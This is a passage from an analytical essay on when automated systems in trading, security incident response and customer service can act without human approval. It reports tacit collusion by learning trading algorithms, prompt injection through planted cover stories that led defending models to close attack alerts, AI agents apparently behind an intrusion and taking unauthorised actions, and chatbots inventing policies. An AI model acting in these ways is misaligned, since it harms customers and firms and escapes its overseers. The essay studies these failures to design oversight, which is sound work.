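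On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened new tariffs on Chinese goods, and crypto prices fell sharply. Exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, according to the data company CoinGlass. No regulator or common rule could stop trading on all the exchanges at once. An exchange that stopped alone would have trapped its customers while prices kept moving elsewhere, and it would have risked larger losses on the loans behind their positions. The firms that stopped buying shares in 2010 had a similar problem, because a pause helps the whole market only if others pause too.

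A common halt could have given customers time to add money and buyers time to return, as the futures pause seems to have done, but it is hard to know how much that would have helped. The tariff threat was real news, and customers who had borrowed too much would still have owed the money afterward.

### Algorithms that find their own strategies

Stock market limits apply to the price and size of an order, or to how much a firm has at risk. They do not depend on why the software placed the order, so they would stop a runaway learning algorithm as well as they would have stopped Knight's old program. They are much less useful if software learns to cause harm with orders of ordinary size.

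Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, summarises two simulation studies that he carried out with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. They used Q-learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error. For every situation it might face, the software keeps an estimate of how much each possible action will earn. After each trade it updates the estimate for the action it took:

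new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + γ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the weight given to the latest experience, and γ is the weight given to future profit relative to current profit. The software develops its own strategy by usually taking the action with the highest estimate and sometimes trying another in case that turns out better. It experiments less as its estimates improve.

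In the first study, several such programs played speculators who had some information about an asset's value. They traded with simulated investors and a simulated market maker. The speculators would earn more if they all traded less. Suppose two of them know that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1. If each buys 4,000, the price rises by $8 and each earns $4 a share, or $16,000. If each buys only 3,000, the price rises by $6 and each earns $18,000.

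Each trader is tempted to cheat, because one who buys 4,500 while the other buys 3,000 earns $20,250. Economists therefore usually expect people to need an explicit agreement to keep holding back, and regulators look for evidence of communication or intent. The programs in the simulations could not communicate, but they still ended up trading less aggressively and earning more than they would have under competition.

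The programs colluded in two different ways. When there was little random trading in the market, they learned that if one of them traded too aggressively, the price would cross a certain level and the others would punish it by trading aggressively too, which made cheating unprofitable. When there was a lot of random trading, they gave up aggressive trading too readily after bad results, although it would have been profitable in the long run. Goldstein calls this case "artificial stupidity". At levels in between, the programs did not collude. Where they did collude, the market became less liquid and prices contained less information.

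In the second study, Dou, Goldstein and Ji used programs that could also plan ahead. When an asset's value rose, the programs bought together and pushed its price above that value. Other simulated investors bought as the price rose, and the programs sold to them before the price fell. This made prices more volatile, again without communication between the programs.

An approval gate would probably not catch either strategy. In the example, collusion means buying 3,000 shares when a competitive trader would buy 4,000. A reviewer has no reason to refuse the smaller order, which is within any sensible size limit and moves the price less than a competitive order would. Only someone who can compare several firms' behaviour over time could see the pattern. Goldstein suggests that regulators may have to stop relying on evidence of communication or intent when the traders are algorithms.

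He also argues that the results should carry over to real markets because algorithms, unlike people, do not behave differently when they are in an experiment. That answers a common objection to laboratory studies, but a more serious one is that the simulated market may not resemble a real one. In the simulations, similar programs interact repeatedly and can learn how the others react. Real traders use many kinds of software, competitors come and go, and random experiments cost money. A newcomer that traded aggressively might break up the collusion. The results also depend on how much random trading there is, and Goldstein acknowledges that there are no data on which firms use which algorithms. The simulations show that collusion without communication is possible, but they cannot establish how common it is.

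In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading models might learn that they profit from market stress and act to make it more likely. In December 2025 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, listed the risks that AI agents might act without human approval or exceed the authority their users meant to give them. It suggested that firms consider where to keep human oversight and how to restrict what an agent can do. Such measures could help prevent failures like those at Knight and Citigroup, but a firm that supervises only its own agent would probably not notice that the agent had learned to cooperate with a competitor's.

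## Security incident response

A security team can't make an intruder wait the way a stock exchange can pause trading for everyone. But the team can cut off its own machines and accounts, and usually reconnect them later. The harm from acting without approval therefore depends on which step of the response is automated.

### The steps of a response

Suppose a program on an accountant's computer starts copying passwords out of memory, as intruders often do to reach other machines. A typical response has five steps.

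| Step | What happens | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Security software notices the copying and reports it | There is nothing to undo |
| Triage | An analyst decides whether the alert is real and closes it if not | In principle, but people rarely reread closed alerts |
| Investigation | Analysts find out how the intruder got in and what else they reached | There is little to undo, since analysts mostly read records |
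| Containment | The team takes the computer off the network and locks the account | Yes, often within minutes, apart from the work lost meanwhile |
| Recovery | Staff wipe the computer, replace stolen passwords and restore data | Mostly not, and wiping can also destroy evidence |

Wrongly taking a computer off the network is easier to correct than wrongly closing an alert, though it looks more drastic. An accountant who loses her connection will soon ring the help desk. If an analyst or a program closes an alert about a real intrusion, nobody complains and the intruder carries on.

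### Worms that outran people

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without help. Slammer, a worm released in 2003, doubled the number of machines it had infected every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes (Hutchins, 2026, *Machine Speed is a lie*). At that rate, one infected machine becomes about 130 in a minute. Nobody could have found out that a response was needed in that time, let alone approved one.

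In the same year, *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon, Voelker and Savage, used simulations to estimate how quickly defenders would have to react to a worm. To limit Code Red, a much slower worm from 2001, to 1% of vulnerable machines over a day, defenders had about 20 minutes if they blocked the address of each infected machine. They had about two hours if they filtered out the worm's code, because one filter stops every copy, while each newly infected machine's address has to be blocked separately. For much faster worms, even the filter had to be in place within minutes. These estimates assumed that every network took part, which no authority could have arranged.

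A patch for the flaw that Slammer used had been available for about six months. An organisation could have taken weeks to approve the patch and still installed it in time, with no need to react to the worm. Without the patch, it would have had less than two minutes to decide to block the worm.

Slow human action can still help after a worm has started spreading. In 2017, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins stopped WannaCry, a ransomware worm, by activating a kill switch in its code. By his account, the worm spread to between 3 and 16 million computers but encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand. Defenders cannot plan on this kind of response, because finding such a switch takes luck.

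### How fast intruders move now

Most intruders, unlike worms, get into one machine, look around, steal passwords and then move to another. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (2019) cites an estimate of two hours between entry and the first such move. CrowdStrike reports 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, 65% faster than the year before, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of entry.

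CrowdStrike sells defence against fast intruders, and its figures come from intrusions that its own staff and software observed. Outsiders cannot check the figures or tell how typical CrowdStrike's customers are. The average breakout time also includes only intruders who move beyond the first machine. If defenders get better at catching slow intruders before they do so, the average falls even though no intruder has sped up. This may explain part of the drop from 48 minutes to 29.

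An intruder can also succeed while moving more slowly than these averages. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack on Hugging Face, where operators missed the alert, ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. A ten-minute approval would have made little difference, because hours passed before anybody looked.

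### Remove the approval or prevent the attack?

In May 2026 The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, ran an opinion piece that argues for removing people from some decisions in cyber defence. According to the piece, software now detects and interprets attacks almost instantly, so the speed of a response depends on how quickly a person decides. It warns that defenders will lose if attackers let their machines decide and defenders do not.

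The piece relies on the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall to an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028. AI tools can now both find flaws and write patches, and the author objects to making those patches wait for a reviewer while attackers are already at work.

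These numbers overstate the case against human review. They measure the time until the first attack anywhere in the world, and most organisations with the same flaw have longer. An hour of review was negligible when the average was a month, and it becomes decisive only if the projections come true. Faster patching also cannot help against flaws that attackers find first. CrowdStrike reports that, of the vulnerabilities it counted, attackers exploited 42% before public disclosure.

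The piece makes a stronger case against approval by reviewers who cannot check the machine's work, which adds delay without adding safety. Its example is Microsoft's "digital escorts", American staff who formally carried out changes to government systems on behalf of engineers in China, often without understanding the changes. It argues that organisations should either slow or narrow the system until a person can really review it, or admit that it acts autonomously and build controls for that. It also concedes that people should keep most decisions, that reversible actions differ from irreversible ones, and that nobody has yet collected the evidence needed to trust most autonomous systems.

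Hutchins thinks the argument starts from the wrong problem. Attackers have automated their work since at least 1988, when the Morris worm infected about a tenth of the internet in a day. He says breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He also says a language model is slow compared with ordinary software such as the WannaCry worm, which could have infected hundreds of machines in the time a chatbot takes to answer "hello".

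He also places the delay after triage. In many organisations the security team can raise an incident but cannot disconnect a server or lock an account without asking other departments, which can take days. If those steps take 30 minutes, an intruder who needs 29 succeeds even if software judges the alert in a millisecond. As Amdahl's law implies, faster triage cannot reduce the total response time below the time the later steps take. An organisation might gain more by letting its existing analysts disconnect machines without asking than by buying software to replace them.

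Above all, Hutchins wants organisations to make speed matter less. Windows can keep passwords in a protected area that an intruder cannot read. Administrators can give each machine a different local password, so that a password stolen from one does not work on the others, and they can block connections between staff computers that don't need to communicate. People approve all these measures in advance, and the measures then work instantly, like a pre-authorised limit.

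His weakest claim is that criminals are hardly using generative AI. It depends on what he has seen of their operations, and readers can check neither that nor CrowdStrike's data. flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a blog post that agrees with his recommendations, criticizes him for accepting CrowdStrike's breakout times but rejecting the figures on AI use in the same report. The post also cites published session logs of an amateur who used commercially available AI tools to break into at least 14 companies.

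Hutchins also points to a British government test in which the AI model Claude Mythos Preview took over a deliberately vulnerable, undefended network in only 3 of 10 attempts. The test covered one model with a limited budget, and the model's success rate was still rising as the budget grew, so the result is a poor guide to what later models can do.

His case for prevention holds even if he is wrong about AI, because a password that an intruder cannot read protects against fast and slow intruders alike. He does not insist on human approval when prevention fails. Because alerts about password theft are rarely false, he would have the computer disconnected and the account locked immediately, before anyone investigates. An ordinary rule can do this without AI. He and the Cipher Brief author both accept that machines should take some defensive steps alone, and differ mainly over how much judgement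 to give them.

### Review every alert, or let the model act

Canale compared the two approaches in a simulated company of 200 people and 343 devices, modelled on Google's published infrastructure. The simulation mixed 73 attacks with ordinary activity that looked suspicious, such as engineers using emergency access during a real fault. The detection software raised at least one alert for 39 of the attacks. No approval policy could affect the other 34, because they raised no alerts.

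Under the first policy, a person reviewed every alert after a random delay based on normal working hours. Under the second, a language model judged each alert. If the model was at least 80% confident that the activity was malicious, software immediately isolated the machine or account. The software closed alerts the model judged benign, and all others went to a person.

| | Person reviews every alert | Model contains or closes |
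|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews by people per day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic containments per day | None | 16 |
| Of these, wrongful | None | 2 |

Automation was about three times as fast and eliminated more than 90% of human reviews, but it contained barely half as many attacks. The missed attacks were among the alerts that the model closed. Of the 76 alerts a day, 16 led to containment and 6 went to people, so the model must have closed roughly 54, although only about 33 were false alarms.

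This suggests letting the model contain attacks but not close alerts, whereas the experiment let it do both. The model would still respond quickly, and people would read the other alerts, about 60 a day. Canale did not test this arrangement. It should contain about as many attacks as full human review, and some of them sooner, but it would save only a fifth of the reviewers' work. Most of the savings in the experiment came from letting the model close alerts, which was also the dangerous part.

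Raising the confidence required for containment from 80% to 95% helped only a little. Automatic containments fell from 16 a day to 14, and wrongful ones from 2 to 1.3. The simulation's high attack rate also makes automation look better than it would at a real company. With 73 attacks in a day and a half, most suspicious activity was malicious. A real company of 200 people might see one serious intrusion a year, while its engineers would still use emergency access just as often. If wrongful containments continued at the same rate, they would outnumber correct ones by hundreds to one.

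The two median times should also be compared with care because they cover different sets of attacks, and those the model recognised with confidence may have been the easiest to contain quickly. The model answered within seconds, so most of its 8.9 minutes must have gone on other steps, such as collecting enough evidence to raise an alert. In a separate test, Canale found that processing events in hourly batches instead of as they arrived increased the median time to detection from 3 seconds to about 39 minutes. A company that processes its records hourly can therefore lose more time before the alert than in review.

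Attackers can also trick a model into closing an alert. Canale had another model write text in places an intruder controls, such as a program's name, and try again after each failure. This model rarely succeeded with obvious instructions to the defending model, but it did succeed with plausible cover stories, such as writing in a file name that engineers had authorised an urgent debugging session. The smaller of two defending models had already closed some of the attack alerts by mistake, and cover stories got it to close 56% of the rest within eight attempts.

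Limits set in advance reduced this problem. In the design that Canale recommends, fixed rules send the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model may close the others only when it is very confident. Across three simulated worlds, 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output, and the model filtered out none of the 25 that depended on it. In three new simulated worlds, it filtered out four such attacks. The rules also had to be right, since the whole pipeline found only 17% of attacks of types its developers had not tuned it for.

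### Right about the threat, wrong about the response

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested a language model as the defender in a simulated intrusion. The intrusion began with a phishing e-mail and went on to stolen passwords, a move to a second machine and an attempt to take data out. A second model played the attacker within fixed rules. The defender had 15 steps to read logs, e-mails and alerts, isolate machines, block internet domains, reset users' accounts and file a report. Some of the evidence contained text planted to mislead the defender.

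Four models played 40 episodes each. All four identified the real threat when they acted, but they often also cut off something harmless. The fourth column is the third divided by the second.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong at least once, when it acted | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
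| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 10.6 |

Barnes treats Sonnet 4.5 as better calibrated because it investigated longer and made wrong containments in fewer episodes. But the fourth column shows that when Sonnet 4.5 acted, it contained something harmless about as often as DeepSeek 3.2 did. Most of its advantage came from doing nothing in more than a third of the episodes, all of which contained a real attack. The test did not penalise models for letting an attack continue.

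Counting episodes also makes the models look more reckless than counting actions does. On average, about 30% of their containment actions were wrong, which is still far too many for a system that can cut off a company's main server. Only 38–54% of containments came after the model had looked up trustworthy evidence about the machine, user or domain. Software could enforce that check before allowing the action.

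Newer models have replaced all four, and the results may not apply to them. Barnes did not test human analysts on the same episodes. The instructions also listed every containment tool with an example of its use, which may have encouraged the models to try them. The study is better evidence that recognising an attack and choosing a proportionate response are separate skills, which an exam on classifying alerts would not have shown.

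Barnes also warns that attackers may plant evidence to provoke wrong containments. An intruder who cannot get into a company's payment system might cause the company's defences to shut it down. Text tailored to the situation influenced the models' actions in 15–25% of episodes, while crude commands rarely worked.

### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

The most damaging failure of fast defence so far was caused by a faulty CrowdStrike update, with no intruder or language model involved. CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows, where it can stop an attack early, and the company regularly sends it small files that describe new attack techniques. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a file that made the software look for a 21st piece of data when there were only 20. The software read the wrong part of memory, and Windows crashed.

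CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft's estimate, 8.5 million computers had crashed. Airlines grounded flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. The company could withdraw the file quickly, but recovery took days because many of the machines crashed at every start before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them one by one.

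CrowdStrike's customers could choose to install new versions of its software later than others, but the small files went to everyone at once. A mistake in CrowdStrike's automated checker had caused it to approve the file. As at Knight Capital, there was time for a check before the release but not afterwards. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of machines and waited an hour, the file would have crashed about 85,000 computers, and CrowdStrike would have seen the problem before the rest received it. The other 99% would have gone without the new protection for an hour, which seems acceptable for a routine update.

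CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over their timing. The outage also shows the risk of installing patches without review, as the article in The Cipher Brief proposes, because a patch that breaks a machine may also remove the means of undoing it.

### Hold automatically, decide by hand

The experiments and the outage support letting software take holding actions without approval, while people decide whether to lift them, what to wipe and which passwords to replace. Under a version of the break-even rule, a hold such as isolating a machine is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real, multiplied by the loss prevented, exceeds the harm from the interruption.

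Suppose an hour of isolation would prevent a loss of $200,000 if the alert is real. If the machine is a laptop and the interruption costs $100, isolation is worth it even if only one alert in 2,000 is real. If it is a payment server and the interruption costs $50,000, at least one alert in four must be real. A single confidence threshold for all machines, like the ones Canale tried, will therefore isolate too few laptops or too many servers. An organisation can let software isolate any laptop but require approval for a short list of servers whose loss would stop the business. It then needs someone on call at night to respond if an intruder reaches one of those servers.

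A hold also has to cover everything the intruder is using. Hutchins describes teams that wipe the computer an alert came from while the intruder continues elsewhere with stolen passwords. The software has to lock the account as well as isolate the machine, but locking an account that a business service uses may stop that service. Microsoft sells a feature that predicts where an intruder will move next and restricts accounts there beforehand. This could save minutes, but it interrupts people whose accounts show no sign of attack. Its predictions therefore need to be more accurate than ordinary alerts, and Microsoft's description of its own product is not evidence that they are.

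It is harder to decide how many laptops the software may isolate without approval. A cap of, say, 20 an hour would limit the damage from a faulty detector or from an attacker who provokes false alarms. But a fast worm would also trigger hundreds of alerts within minutes, and the cap would then prevent further isolations while the worm was still spreading. The number of alerts alone is not enough to distinguish a worm from a fault. A person paged at the twentieth isolation might be able to distinguish them, but too late to stop something as fast as Slammer. The organisation has to decide beforehand whether it would rather risk isolating too many laptops in a false alarm or too few in a real attack.

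Somebody must also be available to end the hold. If an automatic system isolates a nurse's computer at 3 a.m. and the analyst arrives at 9 a.m., a minor precaution becomes a six-hour outage. A rule that lifts the hold after an hour avoids the long outage but lets an intruder who waits back in.

### What the authorities advise

In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The Directorate summarises the advice as deploying agents gradually and limiting them to low-risk tasks. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the guidance calls for human approval of actions "where the cost of error is high", such as system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records.

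These examples fit a division between holding actions and irreversible ones fairly well. Deleting records destroys them, and data that has left the network cannot be recalled. Isolating a laptop is not on the list, but isolating a hospital's main server would surely count as a costly error. The guidance covers agents in general, so an organisation that uses them for defence still has to decide for which of its own machines isolation would be a costly error.

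In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations using AI for cyber defence to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and to keep human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. In August, it joined its Canadian, New Zealand and British counterparts in describing how AI could help at every stage from prevention to recovery. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026) calls human oversight essential but says that strong security fundamentals remain most important, which is close to Hutchins's position.

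Eight days later the British National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance on agents, after several incidents in which AI systems had taken actions nobody had authorised. According to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026), its main recommendations are to limit what agents can access, run them in isolated environments, monitor them actively and keep the ability to shut them down. The last two put a person on the loop. DIGIT reports that the NCSC expects good practice to change as evidence accumulates.

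The same agency is planning to use agents itself. On 7 July it set out Cyber Shield, a project to use advanced AI to "identify, reduce and resolve" cyber risks across the country. SecurityWeek quotes an earlier description of the planned capability as "machine speed cyber defense". FutureScot reports that the NCSC is developing it with the government's science and technology department. The agency worries that AI is shifting the balance towards attackers, who can now find flaws in minutes rather than weeks.

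"Resolve" could mean anything from drafting a patch for an organisation to consider to installing it on thousands of machines. Drafting leaves the decision with the people who run the machines and know what else depends on them, but each machine stays unpatched until they act. Installing the patch everywhere at once would be much faster, but would carry the risk that CrowdStrike took in July 2024. Releasing it in stages, with a way to restore each machine even if it stops working, would limit that risk but take longer.

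## Customer service in live conversation

Callers expect a voice agent to reply almost at once, but the company often has hours or days to carry out a request. In those cases, someone can approve the action after the agent has replied.

### Two clocks

The first measure of speed in live conversation is the silence between one speaker and the next. In 2009 Stivers and colleagues timed answers to yes-or-no questions in filmed conversations in ten languages. According to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, the answer came 208 milliseconds after the question on average, ranging from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish. *Human turn-taking development* cites a newer average of 59 milliseconds across 24 languages. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* explains that people must begin planning their reply while the other person is still talking,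 because it takes more than 600 milliseconds to find a word and prepare to say it. However, many of these gaps come before an "mm-hm" or a filler, not a full answer, according to *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences*. A voice agent can also use a filler, such as "let me check", to make a longer wait more tolerable.

The second time limit is how many minutes a caller will wait before hanging up. A callback removes this limit because the caller no longer has to stay on the line.

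A supervisor can't approve each sentence within the first clock, but may well be able to approve a refund within the second.

### Where a voice agent's delay comes from

Most voice agents work in four steps. A detector identifies when the caller has finished, speech recognition turns the words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it out. The language model may also call a tool, a program that looks something up or changes a record. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) allows 150–300 milliseconds for the first two steps, 500 for the language model to start and 100–200 for the voice, which keeps the total to about a second.

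Callers actually wait longer. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026), a program played recordings of a trucker haggling over freight rates to three voice agents and timed each reply from the trucker's last word to the first audible word of the answer. Two of the agents used the four steps, run by the software frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit. The third used GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that takes in and produces speech directly.

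| Median wait | Pipecat | LiveKit | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply without a tool call | 1.8 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| Reply with a tool call | 2.8 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 3.1 seconds |

OpenAI's published response time for GPT-Live is 0.8 seconds. The model started answering about that quickly by its own timestamps, but sending the audio through OpenAI's service caused most of the remaining delay. LiveKit's detector often mistook the end of a turn for a pause, and in 31% of replies it waited its maximum of 2.5 seconds. Other tests in 2026 found somewhat shorter delays. *TASTE2* (2026) timed ChatGPT's voice mode at 1.4 seconds, averaged over only five attempts.

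An agent that responds quickly can also act on something the caller did not mean. When the recorded trucker said "ok" while the agent was still talking, as people do to show they are listening, the agent sometimes took it as acceptance of the price. This led to a registered agreement in 3 of 15 calls with Pipecat and 2 of 15 with LiveKit, but in none with GPT-Live. Pipecat and LiveKit also got about 13% of spoken amounts wrong, compared with 3% for GPT-Live. The samples were small, with one recorded speaker and default settings. Repeating the amount and waiting for a clear yes before registering anything is a simple precaution that takes a few seconds and needs no supervisor.

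### What can wait and what cannot

A customer who asks for a refund mainly wants to know whether she will get it. The money often takes days to reach her card, so someone can review the refund that afternoon without delaying it much, but other requests are harder to postpone.

When a customer calls to report a stolen card, the bank should block it during the call, because the thief may already be trying to use it. The block is temporary, and the bank can lift it if the owner finds the card, although a false report could still leave a traveller without money for a night. Sending a new card to a new address and repaying the disputed purchases can both wait for a person to check who is calling.

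A passenger who has missed a connection wants the last seat on the evening flight, and other stranded passengers want it too. The seat may be gone before an employee can approve the booking. If the airline's system can reserve a seat for 15 minutes without issuing a ticket, the automated agent can do so while an employee decides who pays. Otherwise the airline needs to set in advance what the agent may do without approval, such as moving a passenger to any of the airline's own flights that day at no charge. An occasional wrong rebooking costs the airline much less than a night's hotel for everyone who missed a seat while waiting for approval.

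A caller says they will sign with a rival unless they get a better price now. The deadline comes from competition, and it may be a bluff. The company can let the agent offer up to 20% off for three months and have a manager call back about anything larger. Some customers will leave before the manager calls. But if the agent had no limit, customers would learn that threatening to leave gets them a discount, and the company would end up giving discounts to people who had no intention of leaving.

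Cancellations are different because the company gains from delay. A customer who has to wait for someone to approve the cancellation of a subscription may pay for another month. As with the NASDAQ dealers who ignored their phones in 1987, the party that controls the approval step benefits when that step is slow. It would be fairer to cancel at once and give the customer a few weeks to change their mind.

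### How reliably agents act

The best-known tests of agents that change customers' records are the tau-bench family, which Yao and colleagues began in 2024. In a typical task, one language model plays a customer with a goal, such as exchanging two items from an order. The agent has the shop's policy and tools for reading and changing its records. Afterwards, a program compares the database with what it should contain. According to *DuplexWorld* (2026), the first version covered retail and airlines, and a second added telecom problems in which the customer must also take steps, such as changing a phone setting. Success fell by 18–25 percentage points when agents had to guide a user through these steps instead of acting alone.

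The tests also measure Pass^k, the probability that an agent completes the same task in all of k attempts. An agent with a 90% chance of completing any task on each attempt has a Pass^8 of only 43%. A second agent that always completes nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth has a Pass^8 of 90%. Both succeed on 90% of single attempts, but only the second always fails the same tasks, which a company can identify and send to people.

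*τ-Voice* (2026) moved 278 of these tasks from text to speech. GPT-5 completed 85% in text, where it had time to reason. Voice agents completed 31–51% with clear audio and 26–38% with background noise and varied accents. These rates are for single attempts, so the rates for succeeding repeatedly on the same task can't be higher. Some of the gap between text and voice is probably due to the need to respond quickly, because a voice agent that has to start talking within a second or two has little time to work through a refund policy, but the text and voice agents also used different models.

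Newer voice agents have not clearly closed the gap. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a separate September test, found that five commercial systems completed 36–45% of calls. The systems completed 56% of calls when the caller had two requests and 24% when the caller had four, although the tasks also differed in other ways. A television in the background cut completion to 9%, partly because some systems ran without noise reduction.

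An agent that does nothing on a call and an agent that refunds the wrong person both fail, but only the second loses the company money. No task in *VAmoS Part Deux* called for a transfer to a person, so the scores don't show which agents would have handed over a call they could not resolve. The survey *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can pick the correct tool and still be wrong to use it. It cites a test in which an agent made an unauthorised change to a record for an insistent caller.

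Controlled experiments with real customers are scarce, and the closest large one is about job interviews. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision afterwards. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers and 18% more people starting work. A delayed refund would use the same arrangement, with software handling the conversation and a person making the decision later.

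### Klarna

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna compared this to the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said that customers now resolved their issues in under two minutes instead of 11, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. It expected the assistant to improve profit by $40 million that year.

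The company published these numbers, which were its own, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The comparison of two minutes with 11 is also hard to interpret if the assistant handled the simple questions and left the difficult ones to people.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the assistant and later claimed that the assistant did the work of more than 800 agents. The episode is weak evidence against the third premise of the argument from speed, that organizations that keep people involved lose business, because a company that had cut back on people decided that customers wanted them.

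### A promise is an action

An automated agent without access to the payment system can still commit the company to pay. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page saying they could not. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the discount.

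In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this a remarkable submission. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but they are likely to find its reasoning persuasive.

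Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed the airline's bereavement policy to a customer. A test that only compares databases would have missed the error, because the chatbot changed no records. Having a person approve each reply would have been too slow, but the error concerned a general rule, so Air Canada could have approved a correct description of the policy months earlier and had the chatbot repeat it.

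In the second case, the reply could have waited an hour because the customer had written by e-mail. In April 2025 some users of Cursor, an AI code editor, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. A user who e-mailed the company got an answer from "Sam", an AI support bot, which said that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. No such policy existed. Screenshots spread on internet forums and customers said they were cancelling before a co-founder apologised. He blamed the logouts on a technical fault and said the company would label AI replies. An employee who knew the product would probably have caught the false claim if asked to check the reply before it was sent.

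In a freight negotiation system that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested, the agent is supposed to submit every price to a tool before saying it aloud. The tool rejects anything above the shipper's maximum of 21,000 pesos, a number the agent does not have. This pre-authorised limit on speech adds about a second to the reply. It works for prices because a program can compare two numbers. A made-up rule about devices has no number to check, so the company would have to restrict the agent to approved wording or have it say that it doesn't know.

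### Setting a refund limit

Suppose an online shop lets a voice agent issue small refunds by itself and must set a limit above which a person decides. Under the break-even rule, approval is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents exceeds the cost of the delay and the reviewer's time. If 4% of the agent's proposed refunds are wrong, a reviewer catches 70% of those, and the shop never recovers a wrong refund, approval saves an average of 4% × 70% = 2.8% of the refund amount. If each review takes $3 of staff time, the limit then depends on what the customer does while waiting.

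| While a person decides | Delay cost | Approval pays above |
|---|---|---|
| The caller stays on hold | $8.00 | $393 |
| The shop calls back later | $1.50 | $161 |
| The refund is pending, with no effect on when it arrives | $0 | $107 |

The agent should have the most freedom when waiting for approval would keep the caller on hold. If the shop already sends its refunds in a batch each evening, a person can check the larger ones during the day without delaying payment. The agent must then tell the caller that it has requested the refund, not that the shop has approved it. Otherwise it commits the shop to the refund before the reviewer has decided.

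The limit is sensitive to the error rate. If 20% of proposed refunds were wrong, the limit with a callback would fall from $161 to $32. Benchmark scores are a poor estimate of this rate because they also count calls in which the agent did nothing. The shop would get a better estimate by having people review all refunds for a few weeks and count the mistakes.

Customers will also learn the limit on automatic refunds. Someone who wants $600 back may call four times and ask for $150 each time, so the limit should apply to each customer's total over a month. The shop needs a daily cap on all automatic refunds, in case a fault or a trick that spreads online affects thousands of calls at once. A person should also review a sample of the small refunds, since otherwise nobody would notice if the error rate rose.

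### The right to reach a person

Several governments now require companies to let customers leave the automated system, but none of the rules in the table requires a person to approve what the software does.

| Place | What the customer can get | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | A person in under three minutes on average, for 95% of requests | In force since 28 December 2025; companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply |
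| California | A person within 15 minutes, or a set callback time within one business day | Signed on 28 September 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| New York City | A one-step transfer to a person, or an alternative if the queue is unreasonably long | Proposed on 20 October 2026; public hearing set for 19 November |
| Ireland | A person on request when buying financial services online or by phone | In force since 3 July 2026 |

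Spain's customer service law covers large companies and basic services such as water, energy and telecommunications. BOE's *Ley 10/2025* (2025), the official gazette text, allows bots, but not as the only channel, and lets customers ask for a person at any point in the conversation. Companies may not hang up because the wait is too long. El Cronista's *Por disposición de la Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención* gives the dates.

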